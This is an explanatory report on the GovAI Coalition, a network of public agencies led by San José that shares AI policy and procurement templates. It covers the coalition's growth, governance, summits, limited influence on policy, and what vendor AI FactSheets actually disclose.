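# The GovAI Coalition: Growth, Summits and Influence

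## What is the GovAI Coalition, and how did it grow?

The GovAI Coalition is a network of public agencies that share rules and contracts for using artificial intelligence (AI) in government, along with their experience of using it. The City of San José, California, founded it in November 2023 and has led it since. Most members are American cities and counties, but some are states, transit systems, water districts and federal offices. Members draft documents together, such as a model AI policy and a model contract addendum, which any government may copy and edit for free. The coalition cannot require members to use them. It is separate from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute also called GovAI.

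### Founding and the first toolkit

The coalition began with a purchasing problem in San José. In 2023, city staff asked companies for more information about privacy and data use in their products, but the companies were hesitant to give it. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, the city's AI and digital privacy team raised this with staff at other agencies, found they had the same concerns, and proposed working together.

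Albert Gehami, San José's privacy officer, described a second way the idea arose in an interview for SPUR's *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024). In 2023, San José issued guidelines for employees who use generative AI, which included checking the output for errors and disclosing publicly when AI had produced something. Officials across the country then asked whether they could use the guidelines. San José started talking to San Antonio, Austin, Cleveland, San Diego, the Colorado Department of Revenue and TriMet, the transit agency for the Portland, Oregon, area. These agencies were looking at the same AI systems and asking many of the same questions. Gehami said that by working together, agencies could divide up the drafting and state common expectations to an industry that no single agency is large enough to influence.

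About 50 agencies joined the first meeting, in the first week of November 2023. Mayor Matt Mahan later described it to the news site SmartCitiesWorld as an informal Zoom call. According to SPUR's article, San José launched the coalition with nine other agencies, presumably the smaller group that had been sharing information before the call.

Four months of drafting followed, which the coalition calls Phase 1. Working groups led by officials from cities such as San Antonio, Long Beach and San Diego wrote the documents, largely outside their normal jobs, and a team of five in San José coordinated them. The coalition went public on 13 March 2024 with an open letter and seven tools. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) presents them as a way for an agency to go "from 0 to 90" in governing AI:

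- The AI Policy is a set of principles, roles and prohibited uses for a city council or similar body to approve.
- The AI Policy Manual tells staff how to carry out the policy, including how to review a purchase that involves AI.
- The AI Incident Response Plan is a playbook for failures, such as a system that leaks confidential information.
- The AI FactSheet is a form on which a vendor gives the technical details of its system, on the model of a nutrition label.
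- The Vendor Agreement is a contract addendum with requirements for companies that sell AI to government.
- The Use Case template gives agencies a standard format for recording what they tried and which pitfalls to avoid.
- The Vendor Registry, which the coalition later renamed the AI Registry, collects completed FactSheets for agencies to browse.

Phase 2 was meant to last a year and get agencies to use these documents. The coalition has since revised most of them. By August 2025, the Policy Manual had become the AI Governance Handbook, and there was a separate FactSheet for service providers and a form for assessing an algorithm's impact.

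### How many members?

The coalition has reported its size at irregular intervals. After the March 2024 guide, the main figures come from its year-end presentation (GovAI Coalition, 2024) and an introductory slide deck (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The source for April 2026 is a news report, Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

| Date | Agencies | People | Source |
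|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 50 | not given | GovAI Coalition |
| March 2024 | over 150 | over 400 | GovAI Coalition |
| November 2024 | over 500 | 1,600 | GovAI Coalition |
| August 2025 | over 850 | over 2,500 | GovAI Coalition |
| April 2026 | over 900 | over 3,000 | Government Technology |

Most of the growth in agencies came early. Their number more than tripled in the eight months after the public launch, rose by roughly 350 in the next nine months, and then rose by only about 50 in the eight months to April 2026. These increases are approximate because the counts are rounded minimums, but rounding can't explain so large a slowdown. The slowdown also seems to have continued. Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* page, the newest source for a count, still lists "over 900" agencies in seven countries, nearly the same figures that Khaled Tawfik, San José's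 chief information officer and the chair of the coalition's board, used months earlier, on 7 April (Tawfik (2026), in *Justification Letter GovAI Coalition Summit 2026*).

People join the coalition individually, through an online form. At the November 2024 meeting, Gehami reminded participants that several people from one organization could join as long as each registered. The totals have consistently worked out to about three people per agency, so the typical member agency has a handful of employees on the mailing list. Under the published rules, one employee's registration may be enough for an agency to be counted, so its council or manager need not have formally decided to join.

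What counts as a member varies on the GovAI Coalition's public list. Its *Join the Coalition* page lists Los Angeles County six times, once for the county itself and once for each of five departments. Corpus Christi, Milwaukee and Gaithersburg each appear twice under the same name. The list includes Los Angeles and New York City, but also the Live Oak Cemetery District, a mosquito-control district, several universities and the office of one member of Congress. It also includes bodies in Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Chile. In *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*, Macasero adds Spain, which with the United States would make up the seven countries.

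That page gives the total as "over 600", well short of 900. It describes these agencies as "publicly" part of the coalition, so some members may have stayed off the list. Other discrepancies look like outdated text. Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025* page lists 700 governments and more than 2,000 people, although the coalition had already reported 850 agencies that August. A 2026 events brochure from e.Republic, Government Technology's parent company, repeats the 700. A SmartCitiesWorld article published after the November 2025 summit gives 700 in its introduction and 900 in Mahan's answers.

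None of these figures is independent, because each comes from the coalition, San José officials or an outlet repeating them. Government Technology discloses that it hosts the coalition's summit. The population figures need even more caution. The coalition estimated that its members represented 100 million Americans in March 2024, and Mahan put the number at over 150 million in late 2025. The 2025 summit page gives it as "most Americans", but 150 million is less than half the US population. Any total also depends on whether residents are counted more than once, since the same person may live in a member city, a member county and a member water district.

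### Who runs it, and who may take part

San José presides over the coalition, and Tawfik has chaired the board. The coalition's website lists eight agencies on the board: San José, Bellevue, Long Beach, San Antonio, San Diego, St. Paul, TriMet and the Colorado Department of Revenue. That list appears to be out of date, because speaker biographies for the 2026 summit describe Andrew Ngui of Kansas City, Missouri, and Danielle Carey Tolan, deputy mayor of Westfield, Indiana, as board members. Further changes are likely, because the San José City Council voted in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit.

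The GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* page lists seven committees below the board. Operations, made up of the San José staff who facilitate the coalition, handles communications and events. Readiness and Adoption trains agencies and gives them one-to-one help with governance. Data Governance works on rules for sharing data between agencies, and Procurement deals with buying. Industry Relations communicates with vendors, and agencies compare projects in Use Cases. Community Engagement maintains a network of academics and civil society groups who can help an agency consult its residents about an AI system.

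This is the second set of committees. The first was built around the toolkit, according to *EP45 GovAI Coalition*, a podcast page from ICMA, an association of city and county managers. It had committees for policy templates, the Vendor Registry, cooperative purchasing, adoption support and finding funding. A person could drop in on any committee as a visiting member, with no commitment, or become a core member and take on tasks. The new structure shifted the emphasis from finishing documents to helping agencies use them, and it gave vendors and residents a committee each.

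Participation is open to almost anyone, but control is not. Only government agencies may vote in board elections, and only they may hold seats. The rules in the March 2024 guide and on the membership page come to this:

| | Governments | Civil society and academia | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the board | yes | no | no |
| Sit on the board | yes | no | no |
| Lead a committee | chair | co-chair | no provision |
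| Attend general meetings | yes | yes | yes |
| Attend committee meetings | yes | yes | most, but none on procurement |

The coalition says the last restriction protects the companies themselves, because a vendor that helped shape a purchase could be disqualified from bidding on it. The rule also keeps sellers out of buyers' discussions of terms. Companies still have many other ways to take part, including the general meetings and the joint demonstrations with agencies.

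The coalition relies on very few people for its day-to-day work. Six committees were reporting in November 2024, with chairs from San Antonio, San Diego, St. Paul, TriMet and elsewhere, but three San José employees facilitated all six. Leila Doty, a privacy and AI analyst, facilitated three, her colleague Angela Zhao two, and Gehami one. Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's chief information officer and a board member, told San José Spotlight that the model depended on "very dedicated volunteers" and that a nonprofit could hire staff with more time for the members.

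### Between the summits

Most of the coalition's activity happens online. It holds general meetings by video, including on 20 November 2024, 29 January 2025 and 27 August 2025. In late 2024 most committees met monthly, and the one on cooperative purchasing met every two weeks. Members also have a shared file system and a Slack workspace, which is open to governments and civil society. The general meetings have a rule against advertising, and the organizers delete sales messages from the chat.

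The Use Cases Committee hosted 11 vendor demonstrations between September and November 2024. In the current format, an agency and its vendor present together so the audience hears from a customer as well as a seller.

In a joint project of the same committee, eight agencies pooled more than 25,000 translation pairs (a government phrase in English and its equivalent in another language) in 14 languages as material for a shared translation model. By August 2025 the collection had grown to 26,900 pairs in 15 languages from nine agencies. The project gained one contributor while the coalition gained some 350 members. This is only one project, and a demanding one, but in this case there is a wide gap between joining the coalition and contributing to it.

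### The summits

The coalition's goals for Phase 2 included a face-to-face meeting by March 2025. It met that goal three months early with the first GovAI Coalition Summit, held at the San José convention center on 4 and 5 December 2024. The city and the coalition hosted the event and produced it with Government Technology and the Center for Public Sector AI, whose executive director also heads e.Republic's Center for Digital Government. About 600 people came from more than 150 agencies in the United States and Canada, and from companies and universities, according to the City of San José's *Local, State, and Federal Agencies Unite to Forge Path* (2024). The city put membership at 550 agencies that week, so at most a little over a quarter of member agencies sent someone.

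The organizers grouped the sessions into three tracks called Champions, Trailblazers and Architects. Much of the program was introductory. Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2024* agenda lists a session on what the coalition is and how to join, followed by one on adapting its templates. Other sessions covered cybersecurity, preparing the workforce, data governance, public engagement, algorithmic bias and the environmental cost of AI. Elected officials had their own series, which began with the history of AI and prepared them to sign a Responsible AI Pledge. Companies were prominent from the start. A panel with Amazon Web Services, Deloitte, Citibot and Adobe came directly after the board's opening session.

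Afterwards the city reported "significant progress toward establishing national frameworks for responsible AI", but it named no such framework in its release. The "AI Playbook for Leaders" listed among the highlights was the program track for officials, according to the GovAI Coalition's summit page. The tangible products were recordings of the keynotes and a summary of session notes. For many members, the main result was probably meeting in person, which they had not done during a year of work.

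The next morning, 6 December, the coalition held a Town Hall for government staff only at a nearby technology museum. The board spoke first, then agencies gave short talks and showed posters about their own AI projects. With no companies present, officials could compare products and prices more freely than on the convention floor, although the published agenda does not show whether they did.

The second summit ran from 5 to 7 November 2025 in the same convention center, with the same hosts and producers. Mahan opened it and then joined a panel with Aisha Wahab, a California state senator, and Sam Liccardo, a member of the US House of Representatives. The agenda had moved from explaining AI to running it, with sessions on when to abandon a pilot project, how to expand one across an agency and what to settle before giving every employee an AI assistant. In a tabletop exercise, teams worked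 through a simulated failure of a city chatbot and drafted their response. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University ran a session on trust between vendors and agencies, and used what participants told them in a research partnership with the coalition.

The city made the biggest announcement of that week. Under "AI for All", three large technology companies agreed to offer free tools and training through San José's public libraries. In an interview with SmartCitiesWorld, Mahan described more modest work by the coalition, including a recent template for data-sharing agreements and a plan for several agencies to seek bids together for a digital twin, a virtual model of a physical place. He also wanted the coalition to move from describing how agencies carry out projects to tracking whether those projects deliver lasting benefits.

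The third summit is due to open on 9 December 2026, again in San José, with two days of sessions and a Town Hall on 11 December. Public employees pay $200 for the summit and $50 for the Town Hall. The program is much more specific about what people will take home than the one in 2024 was. Many sessions promise a particular coalition document:

- a draft framework for governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, from a coalition task force on the subject
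- a primer on AI for elected officials, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National League of Cities helped to write
- a guide for local governments that have to decide on permits for data centers
- documents on buying generative AI cooperatively
- advice on "vibe coding", in which staff build software by having an AI tool write the code, along with an online hub for such projects

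San José will also present software that connects AI systems to city data. The city has published the code so that other agencies do not have to pay to build their own. The framework for agents is still a draft, and it will not be clear how finished the other promised documents are until the coalition hands them out.

The 2026 Town Hall keeps the lightning talks and posters and adds a group discussion on the coalition's future. The discussion comes about eight months into the coalition's change to nonprofit status. Tawfik has promised more news about the change at the summit, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026).

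## Has it influenced federal or state AI policy?

In its March 2024 guide, the GovAI Coalition promised to "advocate for responsible AI at all levels of government" and to work with national governments and international organizations on AI policy. So far, it has mainly turned federal guidance into documents that cities can use. Federal officials have noticed the coalition, and researchers have recommended its work to them, but there is little sign that it has changed a federal or state rule. The clearest exception is a District of Columbia purchasing handbook, which reprints one of the coalition's templates.

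### Turning federal guidance into local templates

The coalition first met within days of two federal announcements. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Two days later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, released a draft memorandum on how those agencies should carry out the order. Neither document contained instructions for cities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had already published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organization. The GovAI Coalition wrote that it had "intentionally aligned" its templates with all three documents. It described its job as translating regulators' frameworks into "fill-in-the-blank" documents for even the smallest towns.

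The GovAI Coalition's first AI Policy template copied its definition of AI word for word from the US Code and its definition of an "AI system" from Biden's order. The incident response plan drew on the NIST framework and on NIST's older guide to handling computer security incidents.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to *NACo Submits Comments to the White House*, by Dowdall and Conover. The rescission did not affect the policy of a city that had adopted one of the coalition's templates, because the city had done so under its own authority. The coalition had also tied the templates to a definition in the US Code, which a president can't rescind, and to a framework that NIST had published nine months before Biden signed the order.

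The coalition then revised the documents but kept their main features. Under the coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025), agencies still review AI systems for risk and obtain an AI FactSheet. An agency that uses the coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) still commits to aligning its approach to risk with the NIST framework. By August 2025, the coalition was also offering members a way to assess how mature their practices were by NIST's standards.

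The handbook shows what the translation adds. NIST describes what makes an AI system trustworthy, but the GovAI Coalition points out that the framework doesn't necessarily explain how to evaluate a system's risk. The handbook therefore gives local staff a simple method for rating risk by how hard it is for an affected person to opt out and how severe the harm could be. To judge severity, staff consider the type of output, the level of oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. This still leaves a lot to judgment, such as whether a chatbot that tells residents how to apply for welfare is a medium or a high risk. The coalition based the method partly on work that a German foundation published.

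States with enough staff can do this work themselves. Alabama OIT's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Policy* (2025) requires agencies that use generative AI to attest periodically that they follow the NIST framework. It lists NIST, the Government Accountability Office and Biden's order among its sources, but not the coalition. The coalition's translation is probably most useful to agencies too small to write their own.

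### Recognition by federal and state bodies

The White House mentioned the coalition once, in a July 2024 list of commitments by foundations, universities and agencies to public interest technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) mentions the coalition in a single clause under San José State University, which was working with the city to train municipal staff in the ethical use of AI and "to support the government AI coalition". The White House did not describe the coalition, endorse its templates or announce any money for it. The GovAI Coalition labeled the mention "White House Acknowledgement" on a chart of its membership that November, which is accurate but shouldn't be read as an endorsement.

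The same presentation has a slide titled "Guests turned into partners". It lists five federal bodies:

- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)
- the Department of Homeland Security
- NIST
- the Federal Trade Commission
- the Administration for Children and Families

It also lists the California governor's office of government operations, the California Privacy Protection Agency and Nate Persily of Stanford University. The coalition did not explain what any of them had done as a partner. The word "guests" suggests that they had spoken at its meetings or attended them. There is a little more evidence for OSTP, which hosted the event where the White House released the July fact sheet, and for NIST and the California privacy agency, which the coalition had already named as regulators whose frameworks it translates. NIST and the privacy agency are therefore known to have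 influenced the coalition, but it is not known to have influenced them.

The coalition also introduced itself to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In slides from August 2025, hosted on the Academies' website, the coalition explains its templates, invites agencies to join and advertises tickets for its summit. The slides don't name the occasion, and there is no sign that the Academies based any advice on them.

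A more substantial recommendation came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, who had interviewed 17 municipal employees in six cities. On 29 March, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked the public in its *Request for Information* (2024) how federal agencies should buy AI responsibly. Four weeks later, the researchers' reply, *RFI for Responsible Procurement of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), praised the coalition's impact assessments and contract language and encouraged OMB to review them.

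They also asked federal agencies to help cities by writing tools that local buyers could adapt and by using federal purchasing power to get more disclosure from vendors. One of their cases shows the difficulty local buyers face. A city had paid a company to rate its streets to help decide where to spend construction money. After a council member noticed that the ratings favored some of the wealthiest districts, the city discovered that the company had produced them with a proprietary AI model. Nobody had flagged the purchase as AI because the city was buying a professional service.

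There is no public sign that OMB followed the suggestion to review the coalition's documents. The researchers' support is still useful evidence because they had studied how cities buy AI. Carnegie Mellon later became a research partner of the coalition, so its more recent praise would be less independent.

Others have cited the coalition as an example of what local governments are doing. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment article described national governments as leading on catastrophic risk and national security, and cities and states as tending to lead on everyday uses. It presented the coalition as a pioneer in responsible purchasing, and disclosed that one of its authors had a connection to the work. *A California Strategy to Leverage Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Public Service Delivery*, published by the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, cites the coalition among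 the steps that local agencies took in the absence of state policy.

### Have any governments written its templates into their rules?

The District of Columbia, a city that also does much of the work of a state government, has come closest. In 2024, Mayor Muriel Bowser ordered its Office of Contracting and Procurement to write guidance on buying AI, and the office produced the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025). The handbook reprints the AI FactSheet as an appendix, with a link to the original, and advises that vendors "should be required" to submit one with their proposals. It credits the coalition's Policy Manual for many of the questions that bidders have to answer, and takes advice on pricing from the coalition's guide to buying generative AI.

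The handbook also contains a contract addendum that closely resembles the coalition's Vendor Agreement, although the office did not credit the agreement there. The addendum defines an "AI system" in the same words the coalition took from Biden's order. The District probably got them from the coalition's template, though it could have copied them directly from the order. The definition was in the District's guidance in February 2025, a month after Trump rescinded the order.

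The coalition has influenced the District's purchasing policy, but most of what the District borrowed is advice. The handbook is stricter about a different clause, which requires vendors to disclose any AI in their services. Every solicitation for services or information technology "must" contain that clause, which the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement credits to California's state toolkit.

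No state appears to have adopted the coalition's templates as statewide policy. The Georgia Technology Authority's *GS-25-002 Procurement of AI Tools Guidelines for Responsible Use* (2025) covers similar topics, including bias, training data and audit rights, but it doesn't mention the coalition and suggests California and Massachusetts as models for impact assessments. In September 2023, before the coalition existed, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to write purchasing guidance, which led to the California Department of Technology's *GenAI Guidelines* (2024). Many governments were asking vendors the same questions at the same time, so similar wording in a state document is weak evidence of influence unless the state credits the coalition or copies its text.

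State legislatures have also left much of this area to guidance. WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, a tracker of state laws, notes that many bills on public-sector use of AI call for reports, pilot projects or task forces and impose no binding requirements. Colorado's Department of Revenue holds a seat on the coalition's board, which gives it a say in the templates but doesn't commit the rest of the state's government to using them.

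### Comments and testimony

The coalition does not appear to have filed a comment with a federal agency, written to Congress about a bill or testified at a hearing. Its open letter of March 2024 was a general statement. According to StateScoop's *San Jose, Calif., forms nationwide government AI coalition*, the letter announced plans to bring officials and companies together and give local governments a voice in the future of AI.

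An obvious opportunity came in February 2025, when OSTP asked for suggestions for a national AI Action Plan to replace Biden's approach. OSTP listed procurement among the topics and invited local governments to respond. Two older associations responded. Dowdall and Conover report that one of them, the National Association of Counties, filed comments on 15 March supporting responsible public use of AI with appropriate guardrails.

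The National League of Cities' *Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025), filed a day earlier on behalf of more than 19,000 municipalities, asked the administration to let local leaders decide how far to use AI in their own operations, including whether to ban certain technologies. The league also wanted federal agencies to define how vendors should disclose the sources of their training data and any use of a client's data for training. It asked for valid third-party standards so that cities could compare products. These requests overlap with the coalition's aims, but the league did not cite the coalition and pointed instead to its own toolkit and dashboard of city AI policies.

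The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. In *Five Things Local Leaders Should Know about the American AI Action Plan* (Panettieri, 2025), the league's legislative director for technology said that public comments, including the league's, had informed the plan. She thought the plan's work on performance standards and its libraries of vetted AI tools could help local buyers. She also warned that federal agencies could now consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, which might hurt local governments in that state. The league's letter put local buyers' requests on the record, but the league was one of many commenters, so the overlap between those requests and the plan doesn't prove that the letter had an effect.

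The coalition's plans help explain why it did not influence federal or state AI policy. Its Phase 2 goals included partnerships on international AI policy, but its milestones covered FactSheets, use cases, templates, adoption, a meeting and an online platform. In November 2024, its External Affairs Committee was working on the summit, a newsletter, LinkedIn posts and questions for elected officials to ask AI developers. The five commitments on its website don't include legislation either.

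Its membership structure is probably another obstacle. The National League of Cities represents municipal governments, but many of the employees who register with the coalition would have no authority to take a position on a federal bill for their city. The coalition's state and federal members may also have different interests from a city's in a dispute over local authority.

### Preemption and agencies as buyers

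Since 2025, the main dispute over state AI laws has been about preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides state or local rules. Most of the dispute concerns laws on private companies, but it also matters to the coalition's members because they set conditions on the AI they buy, through local laws or contracts. Contracts are usually safer from preemption because US courts often treat a government that sets terms for its own purchases as a customer rather than a regulator. This protection is weaker if the government uses its buying power to punish a company for unrelated conduct.

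The first and broadest proposal came in May 2025, when a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state and local laws regulating AI. Consumer and civil rights groups called its scope "sweeping" in NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The House text made an exception for laws that streamline procurement to help governments adopt AI, but it had no general exemption for public purchasing. It might therefore have blocked an ordinance that banned a city's police from using facial recognition or required a risk review before a purchase. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

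President Trump then signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025, the National Law Review reports. It largely targeted state rules on the private sector. It called for a legislative proposal to preempt conflicting state laws, except those on a state government's own procurement and use of AI. In March 2026, the White House released a policy framework that it wanted Congress to enact in place of state regulations, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026).

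The draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, is narrower than the moratorium. It would preempt state laws on the development of certain AI models for three years. States could still pass laws of general applicability and regulate models after deployment, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. StateScoop mentions no separate exemption for government purchasing, but most of the coalition's requirements would probably escape preemption anyway because they deal with systems in use, such as how an agency monitors them and whether staff can override them. Questions about training are less clearly exempt. If a state passed a law requiring every vendor to disclose its training data, a company could argue that the law regulated development. The company would have a much weaker case against a city that asked for the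 same information on a FactSheet before buying.

The coalition does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium, the order or the draft act. This may be partly because its tools work mainly through internal policies and contracts, which makes them less exposed than state AI laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September 2026. Agencies that want particular protections from a vendor therefore still have to negotiate for them in their contracts.

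## Has it changed what AI vendors disclose and agree to?

The GovAI Coalition has persuaded at least a few dozen vendors to describe their AI systems on a common form, a modest gain from 2023, when companies were hesitant to answer San José's questions. Most of those descriptions leave out what a buyer would need to judge whether the system works. There is less evidence about contracts. The coalition has written terms for vendors to accept and helped set up a shared collection of contracts, but it does not appear to have reported how many signed contracts include its terms.

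### Why ask together?

When hundreds of agencies ask the same questions, a vendor can prepare its answers once and reuse them instead of answering each agency separately. Refusing to answer also becomes riskier, because the vendor could lose many customers. In its March 2024 guide, the GovAI Coalition applied the same reasoning to products, hoping that shared expectations would let companies develop "a common solution" for hundreds of local agencies.

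The coalition intended to influence vendors from the start. On 7 December 2023, when it had more than 100 member agencies, the GovAI Coalition (2023) told them "Together we have leverage". It planned to approve the AI FactSheet by a majority vote of the members present, then state publicly that its members expected vendors to complete it. Each agency could choose whether to formally adopt the form. This made it easier to agree on a form quickly, but it weakened the leverage because vendors could see that many agencies supported the form without knowing whether any would refuse to buy from a company that left it blank.

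Even if agencies did insist, the plan would save work only if many different buyers could use the same set of answers, and that has turned out to be a problem.

### The AI FactSheet

In the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a vendor explains what its system does, what data it was trained on and whether that data was obtained legally. The vendor also describes the test data, the system's current performance, its known biases and the conditions in which it works poorly, and says whether customers can stay on an older model after an update. A second part covers oversight, including whether staff can overwrite the system's outputs, how an agency can report problems and whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) counts 23 open-ended questions in the FactSheet. Vendors answer them in text boxes and decide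 how much detail to give.

The form adapts an older idea from AI research. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents in which developers report what a model is for and how well it performs. IBM researchers proposed factsheets for AI services the same year. The GovAI Coalition said in a footnote to an earlier version of its form that the form was "heavily inspired" by IBM's project, and Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* repeats that credit. The coalition's main change was to apply the idea to government purchasing, where the company describing the system is also trying to sell it to the reader.

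The FactSheet has no legal force of its own. Under the coalition's guide, a procurement officer requires it during a purchase, and the agency's chief AI officer, or whoever reviews AI systems, checks whether the system meets the agency's needs. But a vendor can decline unless the agency has chosen to put the requirement into its policy, its request for bids or a contract.

### The AI Registry

Vendors can also submit a FactSheet to the AI Registry without waiting for a purchase. On the registry's first sign-up form, the now-closed *General Vendor Information*, the GovAI Coalition asked companies to commit to its responsible AI practices, to complete and maintain a FactSheet for each system they intended to sell to governments, and to share information proactively. This pledge included no penalty for breaking it.

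Sources differ on whether submitting the form is still voluntary for vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues write that completing it has become an initial requirement for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. The City of San José says only that private-sector members are "encouraged" to submit one. The coalition can set conditions for joining, but it can't decide whom its members buy from, so a requirement for selling to them can apply only at agencies that have adopted it.

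A listing in the registry also does not imply approval. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition's reviewers have mainly checked whether forms are complete, not whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. In November 2024, the coalition thanked five people for reviewing submissions.

The coalition planned to have 100 FactSheets in the registry by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. It fell far short of both targets. In its *Year in review* (2024), the GovAI Coalition reported a total of 37 in November 2024 and asked members to invite their vendors so that the registry could reach 40 by the December summit. Its own latest count, in slides from August 2025, was more than 50 (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

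| Date | Target | Count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100 | not given | none |
| November 2024 | none | 37 | GovAI Coalition |
| March 2025 | 200 | not given | none |
| August 2025 | none | over 50 | GovAI Coalition |
| October 2025 | none | 39 studied | Kuehnert and colleagues |

The figures aren't fully consistent. In November 2024, the coalition listed 23 published FactSheets and 16 under review, which makes 39, not 37. The researchers studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted as of October 2025, including some that were not public, although the coalition had reported more than 50 two months earlier. The coalition may have counted forms that the researchers left out, such as those from service providers, but neither source explains the difference. The highest of these counts is slightly more than a quarter of the number of FactSheets the coalition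 had wanted by March 2025.

Kuehnert and colleagues also write that "hundreds of vendors" and more than 300 public organizations use the FactSheet. Their source is a 2024 article on the website Tech Policy Press, not a count of forms. The claim could still be true, because a vendor can give a FactSheet directly to an agency during a purchase without submitting it to the registry, but nobody appears to have counted those forms. The researchers' other figure, of more than 50 vendors taking part in coalition activities, is much closer to the size of the registry. It is safer to say that dozens of vendors have completed a FactSheet and that the total is unknown.

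### What vendors disclose

The best evidence on the quality of the answers comes from the same study, released in April 2026 by Blaine Kuehnert, Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University and Ravit Dotan of TechBetter. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. They also scored the 39 FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit. Two researchers scored each answer separately and then settled their disagreements. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial information and 3 meant substantive disclosure.

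Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on intended use and its limits. Many clearly stated the system's purpose, such as processing permits or detecting urban blight.

Of the answers about training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten got a 2 and only seven got the top score. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Another said it had used "proprietary methods" to collect its data. Answers that got a 2 usually named a type of data, such as cities' past permit files, but rarely named the cities. That matters to a buyer because a tool trained on one city's permits may work badly under another city's rules.

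Performance was the weakest area. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. (Elsewhere, the researchers count 22 with the lowest score for evaluation.) No answer about performance metrics got the top score. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products on the same test.

Answers on governance were often sparse too. When the coalition asked for links to a company's responsible AI strategy, some vendors left the box empty, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still "in progress".

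One vendor did give a number: "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This looks like a useful answer, but a city considering the product could do very little with it. Suppose the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions. The city would still need to know:

- **What counted as accurate.** The vendor might have accepted any answer that was partly right, or only answers that were complete and up to date.
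- **How many questions it tested.** If the chatbot got 45 out of 50 right, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 900 out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 88% to 92%.
- **Who asked them, and in what language.** A chatbot that was right 95% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Spanish would average 90% if a fifth of the questions were in Spanish.
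- **What happened in the other 10%.** Giving the wrong opening hours for a library is much less serious than telling someone they don't qualify for housing aid.
- **Which version it tested, and when.** A later update to the underlying model could make the result obsolete.

The coalition's form already covers much of this. It has one question about the test data and testing conditions and another about how customers can monitor performance once they start using the system. Better wording might help a little, but this vendor answered vaguely even though the coalition had asked for the missing details.

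Another vendor reported that its chatbot scored 79.5% on precision, against a target of 90%, and defined precision as whether answers were correct and addressed the specific question. It still did not explain how it measured this, so the researchers scored it 2. Yet a buyer learns more from this lower figure because the vendor defined it and admitted that the product was below target.

### How much weight can the study bear?

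The researchers studied vendors and agencies that had already chosen to work with the coalition, and recruited them partly through existing relationships. Companies that avoid the coalition may disclose even less. None of the nine vendor interviewees came from an organization with more than 200 people, so the study offers little evidence of how the largest technology companies see the form. The rubric wasn't designed for the FactSheet, so the researchers had to decide which questions matched which criteria.

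The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings as volunteers. This gave them access to people who might not otherwise have talked to them, but also a reason to be kind to the coalition. That makes the low scores more credible, since they reflect badly on the coalition's best-known tool. The researchers' favorable view of the FactSheet as a way to build relationships calls for a little more caution, because it rests mainly on interviews with people who had chosen to take part.

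The study also did not compare FactSheet answers with what the same vendors disclosed before the form existed or told agencies that don't use it. It can therefore show that the answers are usually thin, but not whether buyers would have got worse ones without the form.

### Why the answers are thin

Vendors gave the researchers several reasons for withholding information. One was that competitors may be able to use public records laws to obtain whatever a company tells an agency. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Another did not want to disclose the company's methods because "that's our edge". These worries were greatest at small firms with few lawyers.

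Many vendors also lack the information. They build products on models from companies such as OpenAI and may have no access to details of the training data. CGP (2026), a federal contractors' group, similarly told the General Services Administration that a proposed AI clause wrongly assumed that contractors owned and operated the underlying model. It said that most contractors only use such a model or build it into a larger system. The group has an interest in lighter obligations, but the problem is real. Local agencies may be able to pressure a small chatbot company, but that company may have little influence over the developer of its model. Some vendors suggested adding standard options for common models to the FactSheet. This would save them work, though buyers would still depend on what the developer had chosen to publish.

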